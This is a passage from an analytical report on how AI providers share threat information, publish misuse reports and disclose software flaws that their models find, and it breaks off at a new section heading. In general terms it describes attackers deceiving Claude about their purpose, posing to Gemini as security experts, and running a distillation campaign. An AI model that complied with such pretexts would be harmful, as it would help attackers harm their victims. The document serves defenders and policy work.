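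The US government also runs a system for this, called Automated Indicator Sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says the system sends indicators directly to participants' security equipment. Most indicators come from government agencies, but companies can contribute. Such a system works well for server addresses, but a description of how someone disguised an attack as a series of innocent tasks probably needs a human reader.

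Police can seize servers and arrest people, and a national cyber agency can reach victims in places where the provider has no contacts. But police can also use a customer's conversations against that customer, so a provider should be slower to volunteer conversations than addresses. It also has to choose which government to tell, because if a state is behind the attack, a report to that state's police would warn the attackers.

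### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six large AI companies already have a way to share information with each other through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".

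The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines vulnerabilities as weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks. It defines threats as attempts to get unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, and members can share details of the people responsible and indicators of their attacks. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

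On a plain reading, the man who attacked dental clinics isn't a "threat", because he used a model to attack somebody else. Provider A could share any jailbreak he used, as a vulnerability, but provider B still wouldn't learn who he was. If he had used a stolen API key, he would have had unauthorised access to the model, and provider A could have shared much more. The definition fits GTG-50029, which relied on stolen keys, better than GTG-1002, which lied to Claude about its purpose. A member could argue that access gained by lying is also unauthorised, but investigators shouldn't have to settle that question during an attack. The members could fix this by expanding the definition to include people who use models to attack others.

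In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use requests. The Forum gave no figures for how much its members had shared and no example of shared information helping to stop an attacker. It has good reason to keep the details confidential, but it could publish counts without revealing them.

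The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. Otherwise, an attacker banned by all six members can go to a company that receives none of their warnings.

The Frontier Model Forum keeps this voluntary exchange separate from mandatory incident reports to governments, in which it takes no part. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A company that feared triggering this duty might wait for its lawyers before telling anyone about an attack.

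### American government channels

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US companies and civilian government bodies defend their networks. In January 2025, it published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily tell it about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, and what it may do with the information. CISA credited about 150 specialists from governments and industry, who took part in two practice exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. The playbook can save a provider time when it first contacts the agency, but CISA also needs enough staff to respond. In September 2026, it was still preparing to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

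The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs share threat information within an industry, such as healthcare or water. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first devoted to a particular technology. It could give AI companies one place to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

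In February 2026, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) was still a draft memo moving through government. CISA official Nick Andersen knew of no timeline for launching it and wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

Another channel, ANCHOR-CI, is a set of councils in which government officials and critical infrastructure operators discuss threats. The Department of Homeland Security announced it at the end of June 2026 as a replacement for CIPAC, which the administration had abolished in March 2025. Industry representatives said some sectors had stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government after CIPAC ended.

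CISA manages the councils and appoints their members. Some cover a single sector, such as water, and others cover a region, an industry or a problem that several sectors share. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* notes that the councils are exempt from the federal law on open meetings, so members can discuss weaknesses privately. However, Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and a health-industry security chief warned that legal exposure often keeps companies from sharing information. CISA was still setting up the system in September. Once it is running, council meetings will suit discussions of trends better than urgent warnings.

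In October 2026, President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had been missing from public discussions of it, and that experts thought this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, reported this discussion but did not mention a new rule.

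These bodies overlap, and a separate federal group, announced in July, deals with software flaws. Meserole urged Congress to improve existing channels instead of creating new ones, because people share faster with those they already trust. He also wanted the channels to prioritize useful warnings over large volumes of technical data. Hersman (2026) argued for a central AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Such a center could connect reports that look minor separately, which no single provider can do. But the AI-ISAC's slow start supports Meserole's argument, and a provider that needs to warn a victim can't wait for a new institution.

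### Privacy, competition and the 2015 Act

The 2015 Act removes much of the legal risk from voluntary sharing. Under the U.S. Code, a company may share a "cyber threat indicator" with another company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. Provider A could send the address of the attacker's server, but would have to remove anything the attacker had told the model about his divorce.

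The Act leaves contracts and terms of service in force. A provider that has promised customers complete confidentiality could still be in breach of contract if it passes on their requests, so it should write an exception for attacks into its terms before it needs one. Providers with customers abroad also have to consider foreign privacy laws, which the Act can't override.

Competition law is a concern because regulators distrust private agreements between rivals, including AI providers. The Act lets providers exchange indicators and help each other investigate attacks, but it does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. One provider can safely tell another about a malicious server, but a promise by all six Forum members to refuse anyone whom one of them had banned would look much more like a boycott. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition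 and export-control law.

Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies over sharing that follows the Act's rules, which include using the Act's procedures when sending information to the federal government. The government generally can't use the indicators it receives to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

This protection has limits that are especially relevant to AI providers. In the U.S. Code (2020), a "cybersecurity threat" excludes anything that solely breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement. Someone banned only for using a model from an unsupported country would fall outside the definition, so the Act may not cover sharing a provider's whole list of banned accounts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, so a criminal's instructions to a model are less certain to count as an indicator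 than a server address is.

The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with the first of several short extensions. The latest, approved on 2 September 2026, runs until 11 December. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA that he says would protect free speech.

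If the Act lapses again, sharing won't automatically become illegal. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies after the 2025 lapse that they could keep sharing, but with greater legal risk, particularly when sharing with other companies. The firm suggested recording the reasons for each decision to share and reviewing existing agreements. A lapse would probably affect warnings to victims least, since a company has little reason to sue someone for telling it about an intruder. It would affect exchanges between competing AI providers more, because they rely on the Act's protection from competition law.

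### When a suspicion spreads

The case for sharing information widely is that attackers can move between providers. Without a warning, the next provider has to detect a banned group on its own while the group attacks more people. Thirty-five business groups told Congress on 1 November 2026 that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, and that defenders had to share information faster to keep up.

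But sharing also spreads mistakes. In the earlier illustrative example, a provider banned 855 attackers and 200 honest customers after human review, so 81% of its bans were correct. Suppose it sends all 1,055 names to five other providers, and each bans everyone on the list. The 200 honest customers then lose access to six services instead of one. All six bans against a person rest on the same review, so the chance that the person is an attacker is still 81%, but a seventh provider that sees the six bans could mistake them for overwhelming evidence.

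Sharing lists of names is especially risky because the name on an account may belong to someone a group like GTG-50020 tricked into passing an identity check. Circulating that name could shut the victim out of AI services while the group moved on to another person's identity.

The 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits encourages a provider to send a warning quickly, but it may also prevent a person named in a mistaken warning from suing the sender. The protection covers sharing and receiving information. It doesn't expressly cover a second provider's decision to close an account, so that provider has good reason to have its own evidence.

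Providers can get most of the benefit of sharing without a common blacklist. They can send observations, such as a server address and what the malware does, and let recipients draw their own conclusions. The sender should state in each warning how confident it is and when the information will go out of date, since an attacker's internet address may belong to someone else a month later. If the sender banned the account and later reverses the ban on appeal, it should tell everyone who received the warning. A provider that receives an urgent warning can limit the suspected account's access while it investigates, instead of closing the account.

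## Publishing reports on misuse

A misuse report is a provider's public account of abuse it found on its own service and how it responded. A private warning goes to people who can act on it at once, while a public report also reaches people the provider would never think to warn, such as security staff at small organisations, researchers, journalists and legislators. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. Much of what the public knows about how attackers use hosted models comes from such reports.

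### From February 2024 to November 2026

OpenAI published its first misuse report in February 2024, together with Microsoft. The two companies described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. Later that year, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. OpenAI has since written about such operations at least as much as about hacking.

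OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 operations disrupted between January and October of that year. In October 2025, OpenAI reported a total of over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. In the summer of 2026, the company moved towards reports on single cases, starting with *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) on 31 July and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) on 25 August. A provider can publish a single case as soon as it is ready, but readers then have to compare the reports themselves to see wider patterns of misuse.

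Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much longer one in September 2026. Google has updated its own series every few months, most recently in November 2026.

Google draws on a wider range of evidence than OpenAI or Anthropic because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who planned to use a zero-day against many organisations at once. Google did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini, so Gemini's records would not have helped. Its analysts instead examined the exploit and concluded with high confidence that the criminals had used some AI model. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack.

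Microsoft also sees attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 it described attackers who stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group using the same method had built and run its tools with Claude.

The main reports differ in what they offer a reader:

| Report | Period covered | Cases | Indicators of compromise | Who is named | Totals or rates |
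|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | Not stated | 5 hacking groups | No | Attackers, but not victims | No |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Recent cases, plus a running count from February 2024 | Over 40 networks in the running count | Matches some behaviour to the ATT&CK catalogue | Some attackers, by security firms' labels | Running count, no rate |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | September 2025 | 1 campaign, GTG-1002 | No | Attacker by code and country, victims by industry | About 30 targets and "a handful" of break-ins |
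| OpenAI, February 2026 | Not stated | 7, none of them hacking | No list, but names some websites and social media accounts | Some attackers, and public figures they targeted, but not scam victims | No |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Since its February 2026 report | Not counted | Names malware and describes how it behaves | Many attackers, victims by industry or country | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Not stated | 2 influence campaigns | No list, but shows sample posts | Attackers by country only, some targets by name | No |
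| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | At least 6 hacking groups, plus cases in six other areas | Yes, for several of the hacking groups | Attackers by code or online alias, victims mostly by industry | No |

The seven areas of harm in Anthropic's September report are hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

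None of these reports gives a rate, such as attackers per million accounts. Adding up the cases would also mean little, because they vary greatly in size. GTG-1002 was a campaign against about 30 organisations, while one of the seven cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) involved a single ChatGPT account used to write articles about African politics.

### Criticism of the GTG-1002 report

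Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 on 13 November 2025, and security specialists were criticising it by the next day. Most objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who found nothing in the report that defenders could act on. He added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable with existing products.

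The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist, known as djnn, as saying that such a report normally contains domain names, file fingerprints, the addresses behind phishing emails, dates, the attackers' tools and advice for defenders. Anthropic had not even named the open-source tools. A month earlier, by contrast, the security company Volexity had published indicators for a group that it believed was using AI.

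Beaumont's two points partly offset each other. If existing products catch the techniques, most defenders could manage without new indicators, but an organisation would still need them to find out whether this group had attacked it. Indicators also let outsiders check a published account, since a company that finds the attackers' server address in its records can confirm that somebody used that address.

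Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude made mistakes but gave no error rate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered similar doubts about Claude's share of the work.

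Some critics thought Anthropic had a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer, which also said that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

Anthropic gains if people believe that powerful models are dangerous and that defenders need them too. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released open models that stricter rules might have restricted. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had fooled its model and used it to break into several organisations, which reflects badly on its safeguards. A motive is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the campaign was invented.

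Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied to the criticism in an interview with CyberScoop. He said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. He also supplied some of the missing detail, estimating that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. He said the hardest part had been building the framework that directed Claude, which took a lot of human work.

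Private sharing is a reasonable way to protect the organisations most at risk, but it leaves out defenders without an agreement, and everybody else still has to trust Anthropic's account of what happened.

The report was still useful without the indicators. MITRE added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue in the entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, so defenders can look up its methods alongside those of other groups. The entry is more cautious than the report about who was responsible and describes the group as "likely China nexus".

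Anthropic's September 2026 report meets several of the objections, though the criticism may not have prompted the changes. It lists attackers' internet addresses, the places they sent stolen data and the names of their malware. Anthropic also says it tries to measure uplift by how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth. Easterly would probably still want more, because many of the comparisons rest on investigators' judgement of what a campaign would have needed without AI.

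### What selected cases can show

A well-documented case can prove that a kind of misuse has happened at least once. The evidence is much stronger when investigators can check a customer's conversations against information from outside the service. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it matched a set of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described.

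In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what appeared to be that campaign, carried out without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched social media for a rare hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on several sites. This is good evidence that somebody ran the campaign even though the model had refused to help plan it.

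Conversations are weaker evidence when nobody can check them, because criminals may exaggerate to impress a boss. Messages from a scam network in Cambodia suggested it was dealing with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify this.

A collection of cases can't show how common misuse is, because the publisher found them and then chose which to include. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had seen. The number of cases a provider publishes is

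R = N × d × p,

where N is the number of malicious operations on its service, d is the share it detects and p is the share of those it publishes. Readers see only R. In the following illustrative example, with invented numbers, two providers publish the same number of cases:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious operations (N) | 1,000 | 125 |
| Share detected (d) | 10% | 80% |
| Operations detected | 100 | 100 |
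| Share of those published (p) | 10% | 10% |
| **Cases published (R)** | **10** | **10** |
| Operations never detected | 900 | 25 |

Provider A has eight times as much misuse as provider B and misses 36 times as many operations. If provider B raised the share of its findings that it published to 20%, it would have 20 published cases to provider A's 10 and would look more dangerous. Ranking providers by their published cases would therefore penalize those that search hardest for misuse and disclose the most.

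The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI counted more than 20 operations in about nine months of 2024, but its total had reached only "over 40" a year later. This doesn't necessarily mean that misuse was slowing down. Both figures are minimums, and the later one covers networks that OpenAI had both disrupted and reported, so the two counts may not measure the same thing. The company could also have spent more time on fewer, larger networks.

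Readers also cannot learn much from what these reports leave out. OpenAI's February 2026 report has no hacking case, but that is not evidence that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT. Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The safeguards on those models may well be the reason. However, Fable was on general sale for little more than two of the nine months covered, and the statement describes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

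Large numbers in misuse reports can also mislead readers. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract its models' private reasoning. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked over 15,000 accounts to the campaign, but then referred to more than 15,000 "users" attacking the chatbot. One operator can run thousands of accounts, so the number of people involved could have been far smaller. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts OpenAI examined.

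Instead of publishing a single total for all bans, a provider could use data it already has to report how many accounts it investigated for hacking, how many it banned and how many of those bans it later reversed. It could also estimate how much misuse it misses by having staff review a random sample of accounts, including ones that no detector had flagged. The sample would have to be very large because attackers are rare, and reading the conversations of customers under no suspicion would intrude on their privacy. Automated review could reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

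### Whether attackers gained new capabilities

In October 2025, OpenAI said that attackers were using its models to work faster but were not gaining novel offensive capabilities from them. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) is more cautious, describing a lack of evidence that attackers had gained such capabilities.

In November 2025, other providers reported more serious misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were using new malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report the same month.

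Anthropic's findings from 2026 suggest that attackers gain more than speed. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, found unknown flaws in a major security product with Claude's help. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The hacktivist wrote and debugged the exploit with Claude in a single session, and it worked against at least four victims. The zero-day exploit that Google reported as AI-built is similar evidence, although Google inferred the model's role from the code.

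These cases refute any general claim that AI gives attackers nothing new. They don't show that OpenAI was wrong in October 2025, because OpenAI was writing about its own models and what its investigators had seen by then. Anthropic's cases happened later and involved different models, some of them probably more capable.

The disagreement also depends on what "novel" means. An exploit for an unknown flaw is new to everyone, while a campaign that once took a skilled team is new only to someone like a lone hacktivist who can now run it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers a Google report on this second kind of gain. According to CyberInsider, one attacker in the same report used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. An attacker who gains enough speed may be as dangerous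 to victims as one who gains a new technique.

Attackers still commonly used ordinary methods in late 2026. When Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks did not use groundbreaking methods (Mancini 2026, The Hill). They exploited problems that nobody had fixed, at much greater speed and scale. So OpenAI's description may still fit most attacks, but defenders can no longer assume that it fits all of them, and the published cases can't show how many are exceptions.

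### The costs of publishing

A report can teach attackers as well as defenders. In its May 2026 report, Google printed part of a prompt from a group that had told Gemini to act as a security expert. The trick is simple and widely known, so the example probably helped few attackers. A complete prompt that still worked would be riskier to publish, because anyone could copy it. A provider can usually explain that an attacker pretended to be an authorised tester without giving the exact words, and can leave an unfixed flaw out of the report.

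Attackers also learn how investigators catch them. OpenAI has seen several influence operators remove long dashes from ChatGPT's text, or ask it not to use them, apparently because readers took them as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who studied how Facebook enforces its rules, then set up backup accounts and kept their accounts' activities separate. People this careful presumably read providers' reports too. Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence linking GTG-1002 to China. Withholding some is sensible if the group could use the disclosure to learn to hide such evidence.

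Some secrets quickly lose their value, though. The attacker may have moved to a new server by the time a public report comes out. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a file fingerprint from months earlier would rarely match the current version. Defenders can still search their records for old server addresses and fingerprints to find past break-ins. To catch the next attack, they need a description of the malware's behavior, which is harder for attackers to change.

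A provider can also publish the indicators once the victims have had time to act on a private warning. It gains little by withholding them after the attacker has stopped using them.

A report that names the wrong person harms someone who may have no way to reply. Attribution often depends on clues that an attacker could fake. Klein said that GTG-1002's operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. He also cited stronger evidence, namely links to the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose provider was likely to notice them, and suggested that they might have wanted the publicity.

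Even an accurate report can harm bystanders. In August 2026, OpenAI linked the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel, to a Russian influence campaign. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some researchers said they had been falsely listed as affiliated with a think tank in the campaign. In October, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that ran a research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI said that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. That statement matters because their association with the centre could now hurt them when they apply for other jobs.

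Withholding a name may not protect someone. Anthropic did not name the GTG-10007 operator who had interned at the security company Sangfor, but it gave the person's university department, province and prospective employer. Former classmates could probably guess who it was, and would have no way to judge whether Anthropic was right. Sangfor and the prospective employer also appeared in an espionage report, although Anthropic did not accuse them of anything. Anthropic could have made the same point by writing that one operator had worked in the security industry.

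OpenAI was more careful in its June 2026 report on two Chinese influence campaigns. It traced one to a private company that it did not name, and admitted that it could not establish exactly which institution was behind the other. But a company has an obvious interest in publicising foreign attacks on its own industry, however small, and here one campaign criticised data centres while the other was linked to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI dealt with this problem fairly well. It reported little or no engagement with most of the posts, published its rating of the activity in the lowest of six categories of impact, and acknowledged that the debate about data centres was legitimate.

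These drawbacks justify omitting details from a report, but seldom justify publishing nothing. A provider that stays silent avoids embarrassment, but defenders it hasn't privately informed learn about the attack method only when someone uses it on them.

### A checklist for a useful report

| What to include | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the attack, its detection and the bans | Security staff, who need to know which weeks of their records to search |
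| Indicators of compromise, with the date each was last seen in use | Organisations checking whether the same attacker reached them |
| The attacker's behaviour, matched to ATT&CK, and the names of any public tools | Makers of security products, who write detection rules |
| Separate counts of organisations targeted and organisations breached, by industry and country | Journalists and insurers. CyberScoop wrote that GTG-1002 had breached at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had confirmed only a handful |
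| What the model did, where it failed, how often people stepped in, and what ordinary tools could have done | Researchers measuring uplift |
| How the attacker got past the safeguards, described without a usable prompt, and what the provider has changed | Other AI providers, and customers deciding whether to trust the service |
| Which statements the provider confirmed and which come only from the attacker or the model | Investigators who want to build on the findings |
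| How confident the provider is about who was responsible, and what kind of evidence it has | Governments considering a response |
| A way to request a correction, and a promise to publish it | People and companies that the report names or makes identifiable |
| How the provider chose its cases, with totals for accounts investigated, banned and restored | Legislators and researchers, who might otherwise mistake the cases for a measure of all misuse |
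| Any commercial or political interest the provider has in the findings, and whether an outsider has checked the evidence | Members of the public deciding how far to believe the report |

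## Handling the software flaws the model finds

A provider's staff and partners use the model to search other people's software for weaknesses, so the provider learns about flaws before any known attack. Usually only the software's maintainers can fix the flaws. The provider therefore has to tell them what it found, in a form they can use, and keep the details from everyone else until the maintainers have a fix.

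Handling software flaws is a light duty for a company that finds a few a month, but by 2 November 2026 Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software alone.

### Coordinated disclosure and how a flood breaks it

Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker privately about a flaw and allowing time to fix it before publishing the details. It starts with confirming that the flaw is real, because a false report wastes the maker's time. When Anthropic's researchers found their first Firefox flaw with Claude, one of them reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues checked it again before the team reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. By then, Anthropic says, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

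The finder then works out whom to tell. Large companies usually publish an address for security reports. An open-source project may have a single volunteer maintainer, or nobody who still reads the email. A flaw in widely copied code can affect hundreds of projects at once.

A good private report explains the flaw, demonstrates it and suggests a repair. But if reports arrive faster than the maintainer can read them, a report of a serious flaw may sit unopened behind twenty trivial ones.

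The finder also sets a deadline, after which it will publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. The deadline puts pressure on a company that would otherwise ignore the report. It is much less useful when the report goes to a volunteer who is already working through a queue of reports.

Publishing a flaw gives users a reason to update but also shows attackers where to look. Attackers can also get clues from the fix by comparing the old code with the new. Capable models make that comparison quicker, so users have less time to install the fix.

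### What Anthropic reported and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, quoted the early figures in May. The remaining figures come from Anthropic's Glasswing update of the same week.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
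| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws known to be fixed | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers would have needed nearly four years at that pace to fix the remaining flaws.

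The true position is probably somewhat better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to look for those fixes and may miss some. Many of the reports were also recent, and maintainers had at least acknowledged 3,635 of them. But a fix protects users only after they install it.

Most of the findings that people checked were real. Six outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, although that count includes flaws somebody had already reported and some that maintainers won't think worth fixing. The model was less reliable at judging severity. By May, according to Anthropic, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with 62.4% of those ratings.

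Companies fixing their own code moved much faster than open-source maintainers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Security with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have fixed by then. Glasswing partners probably also did better with the 10,000 serious flaws they found, because most were in software they control, but Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of these were fixed.

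In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. The fix rate was low because maintainers were short of time and many reports were only weeks old. His complaint about trust is harder to answer, because Anthropic can't publicly describe an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so outsiders can check only the small share of findings whose details it has released.

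### The load on maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. They were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because of such reports. Maintainers have to read a false report and test its claim before rejecting it, so careless reports from strangers delay their work on a provider's good ones.

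After discussing the first few reports with Anthropic's researchers, Mozilla encouraged them to send all their findings in bulk without validating each one. Mozilla has paid engineers and its own systems for sorting crashes, which most open-source projects lack.

By November, 63% of Anthropic's reports had gone to maintainers without an independent check. If the outside firms' error rate applied to those reports, about 185 of them were false alarms. False alarms matter more to maintainers who didn't ask for unchecked reports than to those who did. In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked reports at maintainers' request, but its November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the reasons. Anthropic should publish how many of the 3,225 reports the recipients had asked for.

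Anthropic has also offered maintainers money and tools. Through Glasswing, it committed $4 million to open-source security organisations, or about $800 for each flaw it had reported by November. Glasswing has a far larger budget for model credits, some of which may help with repairs, since maintainers can also use a model to write fixes. Even so, the split between cash and credits looks wrong for a programme whose main shortage is people to check and repair the code.

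Anthropic supports open-source maintainers and contributors through Claude for Open Source. It also works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort incoming reports. Where it can, Anthropic attaches a suggested fix, labelled to show where it came from. A maintainer still has to review the fix, because a bad one can break the software or leave the flaw in place. Paying experienced programmers to do this work alongside the maintainers would probably help more than another scanner.

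### Disclosure deadlines

Anthropic's deadline for flaws it reports in 2026 is 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter targets for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Share details publicly after 30 days, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner |
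| Any other flaw | The same, after 45 days |
| The maker is making progress and asks for more time | Possibly allow 14 more days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Allow 7 days, and possibly 7 more |
| The maker hasn't replied within 15 days | Pass the report to an outside coordinator and publish at the normal deadline |
| A fix is available | Generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details |

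The argument for shorter deadlines is that other people's models can find the same flaws, so each extra week of secrecy protects users less than it used to. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but this doesn't show that a 30-day deadline is generous. The average can include only the flaws that maintainers had fixed, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it leaves out the projects that would struggle most with a deadline.

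Anthropic has already had trouble with the longer deadline. In June, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed 90 days undisclosed, and that 168 more would do so within a month. By November, all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were well past 90 days. Anthropic knew of 629 fixes in total, so as far as it knew, at least 967 of these flaws remained unfixed. Publishing those all at once would give attackers a list of flaws to exploit, but repeatedly extending the deadline would teach software makers to ignore it.

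Anthropic agrees on a pace with each project before sending a large number of reports, except for flaws that attackers are already using. This is considerate, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. If the deadline is counted only from when Anthropic sends a report, those flaws have no deadline until then. A provider could instead send a short list of affected components straight away, so that the maintainer can decide which reports to open first or ask other people for help.

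OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced rules for reporting flaws that the company finds in other people's software. As published that June, the rules left the timing of public disclosure open by default. This spares overworked volunteer maintainers from publication on an arbitrary date, but gives large vendors little reason to hurry. A provider could reasonably set firm deadlines for companies that sell their software and flexible ones for volunteers who are making progress.

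### A stock of unfixed flaws

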